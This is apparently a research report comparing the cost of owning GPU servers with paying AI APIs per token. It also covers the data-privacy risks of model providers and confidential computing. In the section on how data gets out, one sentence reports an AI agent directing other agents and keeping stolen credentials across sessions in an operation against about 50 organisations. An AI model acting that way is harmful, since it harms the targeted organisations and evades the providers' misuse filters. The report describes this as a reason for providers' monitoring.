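Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, recorded the activity of 319 GPUs at Princeton every tenth of a second for ten days in autumn 2024. On average, the GPUs used 29% of their computing units and 16% of their memory. Researchers still typically waited almost two hours for one GPU and two days for several. Most of the jobs were scientific, so the result may not apply to a company chatbot.

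The Princeton team avoided the usual measure of utilisation, which NVIDIA's nvidia-smi tool displays, because it records only whether a GPU is doing anything. An A100 has 108 computing units, and a program that keeps one of them busy can show up as 100% utilisation. An IT department that relies on this tool may think a nearly idle machine is full.

Large providers have idle GPUs too. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied models with little traffic at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, using second-by-second logs of requests to 1,100 GPUs over a week. If each model had released its GPUs after a minute without requests, the GPUs would have been free 48% of the time. About 3,000 more GPUs received no real requests because the company was keeping their models for tests or in case it had to return to an older version. Scale helps with popular models, but a large provider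 that gives every model its own GPUs can waste as large a share of its capacity as a small one.

Memory use is another common measure. *Harvest* (2026) cites averages of 43% in one cloud company's inference cluster and 42% at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. These figures suggest there was room for larger batches, but they don't show whether any requests were waiting to fill them.

These percentages can't be used directly in the cost formula, because a GPU can run all day on tiny batches and still produce only a small part of its full-load output. An owner can get the right figure by dividing the tokens the server logged in a month by the number it could have produced in that month at its load-test rate. A planned purchase has no log yet, so 5 to 30% is a more sensible starting range than the 80 or 90% in some vendors' examples, unless the organisation already has steady work for the machine.

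### What an owner can do about idle capacity

The easiest way to raise utilisation is to run non-urgent work at night. If the $20 server has a utilisation of 10%, adding ten hours of document processing a night at 80% of its capacity raises utilisation to 43% and lowers the average cost of a million tokens from $5.56 to $1.28. The server's bill stays the same, so the organisation saves money only if it would otherwise have paid someone else to process those documents.

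Work that can wait can also fill gaps during the day, provided that the daytime model can be reloaded quickly. Shi and colleagues built a system that moves an idle model's parameters to the server's ordinary memory and lends its GPUs to other jobs. GLM-5.2 took about four seconds to reload, compared with over four minutes for a cold start. They estimate that Ant Group could lend out up to 38% of its GPU time, but less than 8% if every reload took four minutes. Pausing the other jobs instead of restarting them produced 22% more tokens. In a test on one server, about one user request in a hundred waited ten seconds or more for the first token, which may be too slow for a telephone assistant but is tolerable for an internal search tool.

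Departments with different busy hours can share a server, but how they share it matters a lot. Princeton's cluster served twelve departments and still reached only 29% utilization, partly because each job reserved whole GPUs. For language models, it is best to run one copy of one model for everyone, so that requests from the legal and sales departments join the same batch and share each read of the model's parameters. If each department uses its own model, the models can take turns on a GPU, but the departments no longer share those reads. This can still be worthwhile for small models. Cast AI describes an online learning company that put seven models on shared GPUs and cut its costs by 30 to 40%, and by more than 70% after further changes. Other companies will probably save less, since this is a vendor's success story.

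A smaller model needs fewer GPUs for the same work. At 200 tokens a second per user on B300s, a million tokens cost $1.41 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and about a twelfth as much, $0.12, with Qwen3.5, which is a quarter of the size at 397 billion, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*. But installing the smaller model on a server that is already half idle just leaves more of the server unused. The owner saves money by buying a smaller machine in the first place or by giving the freed GPUs other work.

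Organisations with short peaks in demand can buy enough hardware for ordinary hours and use the cloud for the rest. Suppose a company needs three B200 servers for two hours a day and one for the other 22. Owning three costs about $3,170 a day at the reference price of $5.51 per GPU-hour. Owning one and renting two for the busy hours, at the November 2026 rate of $7.21, costs about $1,290. The rented GPUs have to be available when the company needs them, and loading the model takes several minutes. Sending the extra requests to an API that hosts the same open-weight model avoids both problems. Both options send some text outside the company, so it needs software that keeps sensitive requests on its own server.

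## At what volume does owning beat paying by the token?

The reference server costs about $32,200 a month, however much text it processes. An organisation could spend the same amount on about 2.8 billion tokens a month from the leading closed models at November 2026 prices. Above that volume, owning is cheaper than using those models, if an open-weight model can do the job. The server can process about twelve times that volume. But DeepSeek charges so little for one of the models the server can run that an owner would have to run the server at full capacity day and night to match its price.

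### Payback times in the best case

In September 2025 Pan and colleagues calculated how long the hardware for nine open-weight models would take to pay for itself against five closed models. (Their text mentions six APIs and 54 combinations, but their results cover five and 45.) Their formula is

payback in months = price of the GPUs ÷ (monthly API bill − monthly electricity)

The API bill is what the closed model's provider would charge for all the tokens the GPUs can process in a month of eight-hour working days. A third of these tokens are input and two thirds are output. GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so its blended price, the average for this mix, was $7.08 per million tokens.

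Kimi-K2, an older Moonshot model, needs sixteen A100 GPUs at $15,000 each, or $240,000 in total. At 800 tokens a second, they process 507 million tokens a month. Processing the same number of tokens with GPT-5 would cost about $3,590, while electricity for the GPUs costs about $170. Saving $3,420 a month would recover the purchase price in about 70 months, close to the paper's figure of 69.3.

| Open-weight model | Price of GPUs | Tokens a month | Payback against Claude 4 Opus | Payback against GPT-5 |
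|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | $240,000 | 507 million | 8.7 months | 69.3 months |
| GLM-4.5 | $90,000 | 253 million | 6.5 months | 51.5 months |
| Qwen3-235B | $60,000 | 253 million | 4.3 months | 34.0 months |
| gpt-oss-120B | $30,000 | 139 million | 3.9 months | 30.9 months |
| GLM-4.5-Air | $30,000 | 127 million | 4.3 months | 34.0 months |
| Llama-3.3-70B | $15,000 | 120 million | 2.3 months | 17.8 months |
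| EXAONE 4.0 32B | $2,000 | 127 million | 0.3 months | 2.3 months |
| Qwen3-30B | $2,000 | 114 million | 0.3 months | 2.5 months |
| Magistral Small | $2,000 | 95 million | 0.4 months | 3.0 months |

The two payback columns differ so much because Claude 4 Opus had a blended price of $55, nearly eight times that of GPT-5. Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok-4, at $11, fall in between. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro are less reliable. The paper lists the same prices for Gemini as for GPT-5 but shows a payback of 63.1 months for Kimi-K2 against Gemini, so that column must have been calculated from a different price than the one listed.

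Payback time also doesn't measure answer quality. Llama-3.3-70B looks like a better investment than Qwen3-235B, but it scored an average of 28 percentage points below GPT-5 across four benchmarks. Pan and colleagues had set out to include only models within 20% of the best closed ones.

### The same machines at lower volumes

Pan and colleagues conclude that large models mainly suit organisations that process at least 50 million tokens a month or have to keep their data in a particular place. But 50 million tokens from GPT-5 cost $354. At that volume, a $30,000 machine running gpt-oss-120B would take more than seven years to pay for itself, and the Kimi-K2 cluster would take almost sixty. The payback times in the table are based on three to ten times as many tokens.

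The advice to small companies has the same flaw. The paper recommends small models to companies that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month and says they will recover their costs in 0.3 to 3 months. At 10 million tokens a month, a company that ran EXAONE instead of paying for GPT-5 would need 29 months to recover the cost of the graphics card.

A fairer comparison would be with the API price of another small model. At its September 2026 price of $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, GPT-6 Luna would process as many tokens as the card can handle in a month for about $46. Electricity for the card costs $15 a month, so the owner would save $31 a month and need more than five years to recover $2,000.

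The calculation counts only GPUs and electricity. It leaves out the servers around the GPUs, network equipment, interest and staff, and the cost of staff alone can reverse the result. The reference server's bill includes a quarter of an engineer's time, at $4,167 a month. That exceeds the monthly saving against GPT-5 for all nine models, so with it included none of them would ever pay for itself. A single graphics card in an office needs less staff time, but a sixteen-GPU cluster probably needs more.

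Some of Pan and colleagues' assumptions make owning look worse than it is. They assume that the machines sit idle for three quarters of the month and run slowly the rest of the time. For example, they assume the Kimi-K2 cluster processes 50 tokens a second per GPU, whereas newer chips and software process well over a thousand. Their figures therefore can't show whether a modern server pays for itself.

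### How the mix of input and output matters

Most business use involves more reading than writing. An assistant that searches company documents may read ten tokens for each one it writes. At that ratio, GPT-5's blended price falls from $7.08 to $2.05, so an owner saves much less on the same number of tokens.

The owner's machine can also process more tokens in this case, because reading input takes less work than writing output. In the LMSYS test of DeepSeek's model, an output token took 2.3 times as much machine time as an input token. At that ratio, the capacity of the Qwen3-235B machine rises by two thirds and its payback time against GPT-5 lengthens from 34 months to about 73. If an output token took eight times as much machine time as an input token, the payback time would not change, because GPT-5's output also costs eight times as much as its input.

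The ratio of input to output therefore matters only when the API's relative prices for input and output tokens differ from the relative machine time the owner needs to process them. The gap between the time needed to read a token and to write one is wider on small, lightly used machines than on large clusters. The true payback time for these small machines is probably between 34 and 73 months.

### Break-even volumes in late 2026

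The reference server can hold DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, in 4-bit form. According to SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200*, each GPU processes a total of 1,599 input and output tokens a second when prompts have about 8,000 tokens, answers have about 1,000, and each user gets 50 tokens a second. At that rate per GPU, eight GPUs at full load process 33.6 billion tokens a month, at $0.96 per million.

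The benchmark lists higher output at 75 and 100 tokens a second per user, but those results come from software that can spread the work over several servers. They may not apply to an owner with only one.

The table shows how many tokens $32,200 buys from each alternative at the same eight-to-one ratio, with no discount for repeated input. The last column gives that volume as a percentage of the server's capacity. If the percentage is above 100%, the server can't process enough tokens to justify its cost.

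| Alternative | Price per million, input / output | Blended price | Break-even volume a month | Share of server's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $11.56 | 2.8 billion | 8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot | $2 / $10 | $2.89 | 11.1 billion | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro from DeepSeek, spread evenly over the week | about $0.80 / $2.39 | $0.97 | 33.0 billion | 98% |
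| DeepSeek V4 Pro from DeepSeek, off-peak only | $0.66 / $1.98 | $0.81 | 39.9 billion | 119% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro from Ionstream | $0.149 / $1.48 | $0.30 | 108 billion | 322% |

The Claude price comes from Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the GPT price from *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the tracker ModelIndex. Both date from November. Willison reported Kimi's price in October. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists the company's rates as of September, and ModelIndex's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists Ionstream's as of October 3.

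An organisation can first check its monthly bill for closed models, without counting tokens. If the bill is above $32,200, the monthly cost of the server, and DeepSeek V4 Pro could do the same work, the server is cheaper. Few businesses spend that much. *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?* (2026), published in July by Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, reports a median monthly token bill of $2,246, about a fourteenth of the server's cost. The average was $140,842, because a few businesses spend far more than the rest.

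Owning hardware for work that can wait pays off only at a higher volume. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI charges half price for batch jobs, which doubles the break-even volume to 5.6 billion tokens. An owner who runs such jobs at night on otherwise idle hardware should value them at the batch price.

Caching lowers the bill further for agents, because most of the text they send is repeated. Astra charges $0.40 per million tokens for input already in its cache and $10 for new input that it adds to the cache. The median request in the AgentX benchmark has about 142,000 tokens, with 92.6% of the input cached. Astra charges about 17.5 cents for it, compared with $1.15 without caching. At that price, the server has to handle about 183,000 such requests a month, or 26 billion tokens, to pay for itself. The owner's server can reuse its caches too, which makes that volume easier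 to handle. DeepSeek's off-peak charge for the same request is about one cent.

### Why the same model is so hard to beat

At 2.8 billion tokens a month, the server and the closed model cost an organisation the same. Using DeepSeek V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own API would cost about $2,700 for the same volume, a twelfth as much. Nearly all the saving comes from switching to a cheaper model, which doesn't require buying hardware. Comparing owned hardware only with closed models makes this saving look like a benefit of owning the hardware.

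The maker of a closed model controls who may sell it, and the price has to help pay for the model's development. ModelIndex lists 22 providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, and competition between them pushes the price towards the cost of running it.

A host also has lower costs than a small owner. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts a hyperscaler's cost of owning a B200 at $1.73 an hour in July 2026, compared with $5.51 for the reference buyer. At $1.73, a million tokens cost $0.30 at full load, almost exactly what Ionstream charges. SemiAnalysis labels the $1.73 "hyperscaler pricing" on its benchmark page, which readers could easily mistake for a rental price. Customers paid about four times as much to rent a B200 in November.

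The owner's higher costs can be put into a formula. If both sides get the same output from a fully loaded GPU, the owner has to achieve a utilisation above

host's utilisation × (owner's hourly cost ÷ host's hourly cost) ÷ (1 + host's markup)

If a host runs its GPUs at 60% utilisation, adds a 20% markup and pays $3.89 an hour, the earlier estimate for a large cloud company, the owner needs 71% utilisation to break even. If the same host pays $1.73, the owner needs 159%, which is impossible.

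The cheapest offers may be lower quality. ModelIndex measured Ionstream's speed at 27 tokens a second, about half what the table assumes for the server. An owner who accepted 30 tokens a second could process 36% more, which would lower the cost at full load to $0.70 per million tokens, still more than twice Ionstream's price. The lowest prices may also be temporary, or come from companies willing to lose money to win customers.

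DeepSeek charges double between 01:00 and 04:00 and between 06:00 and 10:00 UTC on weekdays, roughly the Chinese working day. An American office would pay the off-peak price during its working hours, so the 119% in the table applies, and its server would lose money even if it were never idle.

Owning is more likely to be worthwhile for someone with unusually low costs. If the reference server cost $417,000, its January 2026 price, the threshold against DeepSeek's average price would be 75% instead of 98%. That is still more than the 5 to 30% a new owner should expect.

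The comparison changes if an organisation has trained its own version of an open-weight model. A host can't combine requests for that version with other customers' requests for the original, so it may have to set aside whole GPUs and charge for their idle time. The organisation is then choosing between owned and rented GPUs, and the original model's API price is of little use in that comparison.

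### Token prices fell while GPU rents rose

The cost of renting a B200 rose by more than half in the year to late November 2026, while token prices fell. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (November 30), Phillips (2026) attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

How far token prices have fallen depends on the measure used. Phillips (2026) notes in *The AI boom has a new complication* that no single price covers all AI use. List prices for the leading models have fallen fairly slowly. Anthropic cut the price of its Fable and Mythos models by 20% in November, and GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less than GPT-6 Astra did in September.

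The effective price businesses pay per token has fallen faster. It fell by 41% between March and September, according to Ramp data cited in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). *Chart of the Day* (Kedrosky, 2026) mentions a thirteenfold fall in a year. These larger figures can include savings from choosing cheaper models, which a customer who stays with one model doesn't get.

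Discounts on cached input can also lower a bill, and a comparison of only input and output prices would miss them. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it cut the price of cache reads from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens and left its other prices unchanged. In *Two Meters*, the developer paddo (2026) had priced ten days of coding sessions at list rates and found that cache reads made up 67% of the total for the previous model.

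Prices sometimes rise. In August DeepSeek announced a peak-hour price for its V4 models that would be four times the existing rate, according to PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Introduces Peak-Hour Pricing That Quadruples Current Levels* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. V4 Pro had cost $0.435 for input and $0.87 for output. At the eight-to-one ratio, even its new off-peak price is about two thirds higher than the old price.

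Phillips concludes that AI companies' costs exceed what they can charge, and that the gap is growing. The two price trends alone don't prove this, because a GPU-hour can now produce more tokens. If rents rise by 57% and token prices halve, a provider can keep the same margin by processing 3.1 times as many tokens per GPU-hour. Better software, smaller models and caching could achieve much of that. But if the price war has pushed token prices below cost, providers will eventually have to raise them, and hardware owners would avoid the increase.

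Higher GPU rents strengthen the case for owning over renting, while cheaper tokens weaken the case for owning over using an API. An organisation that rents GPUs by the hour to run a popular open-weight model pays the higher rents without benefiting from the cheaper tokens.

### What falling prices do to a four-year investment

A server's price is fixed once the owner buys it, but an API customer benefits from every later price cut. The next table shows an organisation that uses 4 billion tokens a month. The blended price of the leading closed models starts at $11.56 and halves at the end of each year.

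| Year | API bill | Cost of owning | Saving from owning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $554,700 | $386,200 | $168,500 |
| 2 | $277,300 | $386,200 | −$108,900 |
| 3 | $138,700 | $386,200 | −$247,500 |
| 4 | $69,300 | $386,200 | −$316,900 |
| **Total** | **$1,040,000** | **$1,544,800** | **−$504,800** |

If prices had stayed constant, the same server would have saved about $674,000. The owner could limit the loss by selling early. By the third year, the API bill is less than the roughly $198,000 a year it costs to run the server, so it makes sense to stop using the server even though it still works.

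If prices halve every year, the organisation would need a starting bill of about $68,700 a month, just over twice the server's monthly cost, to break even over four years. At today's price, that buys 5.9 billion tokens a month. If prices fell by only 20% a year, 3.8 billion would be enough. Ramp's effective price has recently fallen faster than a yearly halving, at a rate of about 65% a year, but recent cuts to list prices suggest a slower decline.

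Growing use can make up for falling prices. If the organisation in the table doubled its volume each year, its API bill would stay at $554,700 and owning would save $168,500 every year. By the fourth year it would use 32 billion tokens a month, just under the server's capacity.

Growth of this kind has been common. Tunguz (2026) reports in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* that businesses in Ramp's data used 11.1 times as many tokens and spent 4.7 times as much. He says prices fell 43%, though the usage and spending figures imply 58%. More recently, according to Kedrosky, spending on OpenRouter has levelled off, so growth in use is only just offsetting lower prices. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told Phillips that the companies using AI most are "slowing down their spends the fastest." Those companies are also the most likely to have enough work for a server.

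Growth in volume doesn't make owning more competitive with an API for the same model, because the server is already full at the break-even volume. If DeepSeek halved its price, the owner would need to process twice as many tokens on the same machine to break even. Better software may provide some of that increase, and a newer open-weight model may give better answers for the same work. But API hosts can use the same software and models, and replace their GPUs sooner.

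### How vendors reach better results

Lenovo's July 2026 study finds that owning eight B200s is cheaper than renting them from AWS if the buyer uses them for more than 5.3 hours a day. The reference server needs about 18 hours of use a day to break even. Lenovo compares an ownership cost of $3.18 per GPU-hour with AWS's list price of $14.28, which is about twice the $7.21 on Silicon Data's index. Changing only the rent to $7.21 raises Lenovo's threshold to 10.6 hours. The remaining difference is because the reference server's costs include interest and staff, and assume a higher server price and a shorter life.

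Lenovo also claims that running DeepSeek-R1 on an owned server costs about one-seventeenth as much as using an API, $0.13 per million output tokens against $2.19. This assumes that a server with eight B300s generates 70,000 tokens every second for five years. That speed comes from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that tests machines at full load. At 10% utilisation, the cost would be $1.36 per million tokens.

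The API price also dates from 2025. By September 2026, DeepSeek's newer V4 Flash cost $0.66 for output off-peak. However, Lenovo leaves out the API's input charges, which makes the API look cheaper than it is.

A second example went out of date even faster. Lenovo puts the cost of running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on an owned server at $0.159 per million output tokens, an eighth of the price of GPT-5.4 nano. By September, GPT-6 Luna cost $0.50, so the server would have to run at 32% of capacity or more to match that price.

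Onetera, a Lenovo customer that makes software for local governments, says it cut the cost of some tasks from $4.75 per million tokens to between $0.10 and $0.15. In its 40-day pilot, one of the server's eight GPUs handled all the traffic. Lenovo presents the other seven as room to grow, but Onetera has to pay for them even if its traffic doesn't grow.

IntuitionLabs also sells private inference, yet it finds no break-even point that applies to everyone. It cites a published model in which costs range from $0.21 to $15.25 per million output tokens. On the same H100s, changing only the number of requests changed the cost by a factor of 17.5 to 36.3. IntuitionLabs also cites a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, in which open-weight models' share of business use fell from 19% to 11% in a year, so cheaper tokens alone have not persuaded most companies to switch.

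The chipmaker AMD argues for running AI on laptops and desktops. Its *Cloud AI Costs Are Growing* (2026) presents a calculator in which a company with 500 AMD AI computers does half its AI work on them and saves 40 to 60% over three years. Running everything locally usually pays for itself within 24 months.

The result depends on very heavy use. AMD assumes that each employee processes 5.7 million input tokens and 574,000 output tokens a day. At $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, with no caching, that would cost about $1,440 per employee a month, or $720,000 for the company, five times the average in Ramp's data. Caching at the rate in the agent benchmark would cut the bill by more than half.

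A typical laptop would also be slow at that much work. At the memory speed assumed earlier, Qwen3.8 27B writes at most 11 tokens a second, so 574,000 tokens would take over 14 hours. A mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters could write them in about an hour and a half, plus the time to read the input. But the company would then be comparing a small model with a far more capable one, so it should first check a small model's API price. On GPT-6 Luna, each employee's tokens would cost about 86 cents a day.

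The 60% saving depends on another assumption. If half the tokens still go to the same cloud model at the same price, the cloud bill falls by only half, and the company still has to pay for its own computers.

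## What are the risks of sending sensitive data to a provider, and can they be removed?

An organisation can remove most of the risks of sending data to a model provider. The strongest practical protection, confidential computing, is meant to stop even the cloud company's staff from reading the text, and on current GPUs it can reduce speed by as little as 1 to 3%. The customer still has to trust the chip makers. Running the model locally avoids sending data to a provider but makes the organisation responsible for its own security. Many owners do this badly. In April 2026, one search found over 25,000 model servers exposed to the internet.

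### How data gets out

Most of the other risks grow with the amount of text a provider keeps in its logs. OpenAI normally keeps API logs for no more than 30 days. In June 2026 Anthropic set a 30-day minimum for its strongest models, starting with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says this is needed because attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts, so a filter that checks one request at a time misses them. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

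**Training.** A model can repeat text it was trained on. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues used about $200 of ChatGPT queries to extract over 10,000 memorised passages, some containing personal details. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they don't train on business customers' data without permission. Consumer accounts have weaker terms. Since autumn 2025, for example, Anthropic has trained on consumer conversations unless the user opts out, so an employee who pastes a contract into a personal account loses the protection of the employer's business terms.

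**Staff review.** Automated filters pass suspicious content to the provider's staff, and the filters make mistakes. In 2022 The New York Times reported that Google had flagged photographs a father took of his small son for a doctor. After a Google reviewer looked at them, the company reported the father to the authorities, and the police cleared him.

**Breaches.** In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz reported the problem.

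A court can override a provider's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep all of its output logs so that The New York Times could look for copyright violations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. OpenAI called the order an overreach and appealed. The two sides later agreed to end this requirement as of September 26, and Judge Ona Wang approved the agreement on October 9. Under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI still has to keep the logs it had already set aside.

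OpenAI (2025) describes these as limited data from April to September 2025, which only a small legal and security team can open. It no longer has to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Wang told OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from before the company installed a filter against repeating protected text. The preservation order affected people who had nothing to do with the dispute. API customers with zero data retention were not affected, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

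**Traffic patterns.** Encryption hides the words of an answer but not the size and timing of the packets that carry it. Anyone with access to the network between the user and the model, such as an internet provider, can see these patterns. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers used them to guess the topic of conversations with 28 models. For many of the models, they identified 5 to 20% of the conversations on a sensitive topic with no false alarms, even when only one conversation in 10,000 was about that topic. Several providers have since added random padding to their answers.

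### What contracts and zero data retention cover

Zero data retention means the provider does not keep prompts or answers after processing a request. It is the strongest term in an ordinary API contract, but OpenAI's version has several exceptions.

Zero retention covers only some services. OpenAI excludes batch jobs, uploaded files, fine-tuning and hosted agents, all of which can store content until the customer deletes it. An organisation with confidential documents therefore has to choose between the half-price batch rate and zero retention. Prompt caching can leave encrypted intermediate results on the GPU machines for up to 24 hours. If a filter flags an image as possible child abuse material, OpenAI keeps it for manual review even under zero retention. When a model calls an outside tool, the tool's owner decides how long to keep what it receives.

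OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from an individual customer for certain models, with written notice. Under one form of withdrawal, OpenAI staff may read content that the company's filters flag.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the 30-day minimum retention period to every version of Fable and Mythos, the company's best models. Eligible customers can temporarily get zero retention on the Fable models for their own internal applications. Older Claude models keep the previous terms. The closed model with the most private ordinary terms may therefore not be the most capable.

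In 2026 both companies developed much the same replacement. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys, and the provider's automated systems search them for signs of misuse, but the provider's staff cannot read them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed such a system, called Private Safety Processing, in August. When the system finds a problem, OpenAI receives only a signal indicating the kind of activity.

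Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November. It sends the customer's security team a report that contains no prompts or responses, according to Pogorelec. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but the customer's cloud company bills for storing the data, reading and writing it, and transferring it out. The cloud company runs the monitoring on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments. Microsoft's service did not yet support Enterprise Frontier Safeguards at launch.

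These systems address two of the main objections, the provider's archive and its staff. But the provider's machines still process every request as readable text, and the customer relies on a promise about what else happens to it there. Customer-held keys don't change this, because they protect stored text, which must be decrypted before the model can process it. The customer also now has an archive that it wouldn't have under plain zero retention. An intruder could steal it, and a court could order the customer to produce it.

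### Removing names before sending

Software can replace names, dates and addresses with placeholders before a prompt leaves the organisation and restore them in the answer, but even good software misses some. *De-identification of patient notes with recurrent neural networks* (Dernoncourt et al., 2017) reports systems that missed 2.6% of the identifiers in one collection of hospital notes and 0.75% in another. If letters contain ten identifiers each, and every identifier has an independent 2.6% chance of being missed, about 23% of letters will still contain at least one. At a 0.75% chance, about 7% will. These systems were trained on similar notes, so a general tool may do worse on an organisation's own documents.

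The text that remains can also identify people. For example, a note about "the mayor's rare blood disease" identifies the patient without giving a name. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 guess personal details about Reddit users from their comments, such as where they lived, their age and their income. Its first guess was correct up to 85% of the time, and standard anonymisation software did not prevent this.

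Placeholders work best for routine tasks in which identities don't matter, such as sorting complaints. They don't protect a secret formula or unreleased source code, because the content itself is sensitive.

### A private instance in the customer's own cloud account

Amazon, Google and Microsoft let customers use closed models from within the customers' own cloud accounts. Customers can apply their existing access rules and audit logs, and may not need a contract with another company. But the cloud company still runs the model, and the model maker's terms may apply too. Anthropic, for example, enforces its 30-day rule on all three clouds.

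If an organisation rents GPUs in its own cloud account and runs an open-weight model there, no model provider receives its text, and it decides what to log. This removes the risks that a provider could train on the text, that the provider's staff could read it, or that a lawsuit against the provider could expose it. The cloud company is still a risk because it controls the underlying machine. AWS says its employees have no way to read the memory of a customer's server, but a customer renting an ordinary server cannot check such a claim. The customer could also expose its own data, for example by making a storage folder public.

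### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing replaces the cloud company's promise with a technical check. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how it works on a server with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. A typical deployment goes through these steps:

1. The processor creates a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off part of the server, and encrypts its memory with keys that the cloud company's software never holds. The GPU starts in a matching protected mode, and data travels between the chips in encrypted form.
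2. The hardware takes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that leads back to the chip maker. Engineers call this signed proof an attestation.
3. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it expects.
4. If both match, the customer releases the keys that unlock the data, and they work only inside the protected area.

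If someone at the cloud company installed an altered program that copied prompts, its fingerprint would differ and the customer's keys would stay locked. But the check only identifies the software, so it will still succeed if the approved program itself writes prompts to a log. Somebody has to read the code to catch that.

### What it costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, ran the same models with and without protection on a server with eight B200s. Protection reduced throughput by about 1 to 3% when the software was well configured, but by 30 to 40% in some standard configurations.

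Most of that difference comes from starting the many small programs that make up one step of a model. Each start takes about 12 microseconds longer in protected mode, because the CPU has to send the command over an encrypted channel. In a synthetic test with 181 starts per step, a step took 6.4 milliseconds instead of 2.6. When the software bundled the 181 starts into a single command, the slowdown fell to 4%. Splitting a model over several GPUs adds a delay that bundling can't remove, because the GPUs encrypt what they send each other.

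Results for the older H100 vary more. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured losses of 4 to 8%, which shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on Google Cloud, which lost 15.0% and 17.5% of their normal throughput. The paper gives these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the lower, protected speed. The larger model also reached its limit with fewer simultaneous users. Wang, Waqas and Smith advise buyers of similar systems to start with 15 to 25% spare capacity.

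At $7.21 per GPU-hour, a 3% loss of throughput adds 22 cents to the cost of the work a GPU would otherwise do in an hour, and a 17.5% loss adds $1.53. An organisation whose GPU is half idle pays nothing extra in either case, though its users wait slightly longer.

Availability can be a bigger obstacle than speed. The H100 option that Wang and colleagues tested on Google Cloud has a single GPU with 80 GB of memory, far too little for the best open-weight models.

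### Apple's and Google's private clouds

Large companies have added to this basic design in two consumer services. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for its phones, and at first ran it only on Apple's own chips. In June 2026 Apple extended it to Google's data centres, where it runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the safeguards the company uses in addition to confidential computing. Apple keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system, to make it harder for someone to add one that has been tampered with. For parts that could leak user data, proof of which software is running depends on chips from at least two independent vendors. Apple's devices send data only to software that Apple has approved, and the company promises to publish all of that software for outside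 researchers to inspect. It planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on the company's own chips. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) states that user data is "not available to anyone other than the user, including Google." The servers have no administrator access, even for emergencies, and discard the data at the end of a session. Outside companies operate relays that hide the user's internet address.

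Google hired the security firm NCC Group, which spent 100 working days reviewing the system. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) found no serious vulnerability. One weakness in the relay might let an attacker identify users from the timing of their requests, though Google replied that the traffic of many users makes this hard. They qualified Google's main claim, concluding that the system protects users well against a rogue employee but that Google as an organisation could still expose the data, because it builds the chips and runs the service that decides which software to trust.

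At launch, Google's system was also harder for outsiders to check than Apple's is meant to be. Google published fingerprints of the server programs but planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence only later. Apple's use of a second vendor addresses the problem NCC Group raised, because Google could not fake the attestation evidence alone. The second vendor does not protect users from Apple, which chooses the software.

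### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device placed between the processor and its memory observes the encrypted traffic. SC Media reported that cheap, off-the-shelf electronics were enough to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected areas. Earlier attacks of this kind had worked only on an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek.

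The attack also affects NVIDIA's GPUs, even though it doesn't target them directly. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that a GPU's protection works only with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. An attacker who has the CPU's signing key can forge the proof that the customer checks, so the check succeeds even though the model is running without protection.

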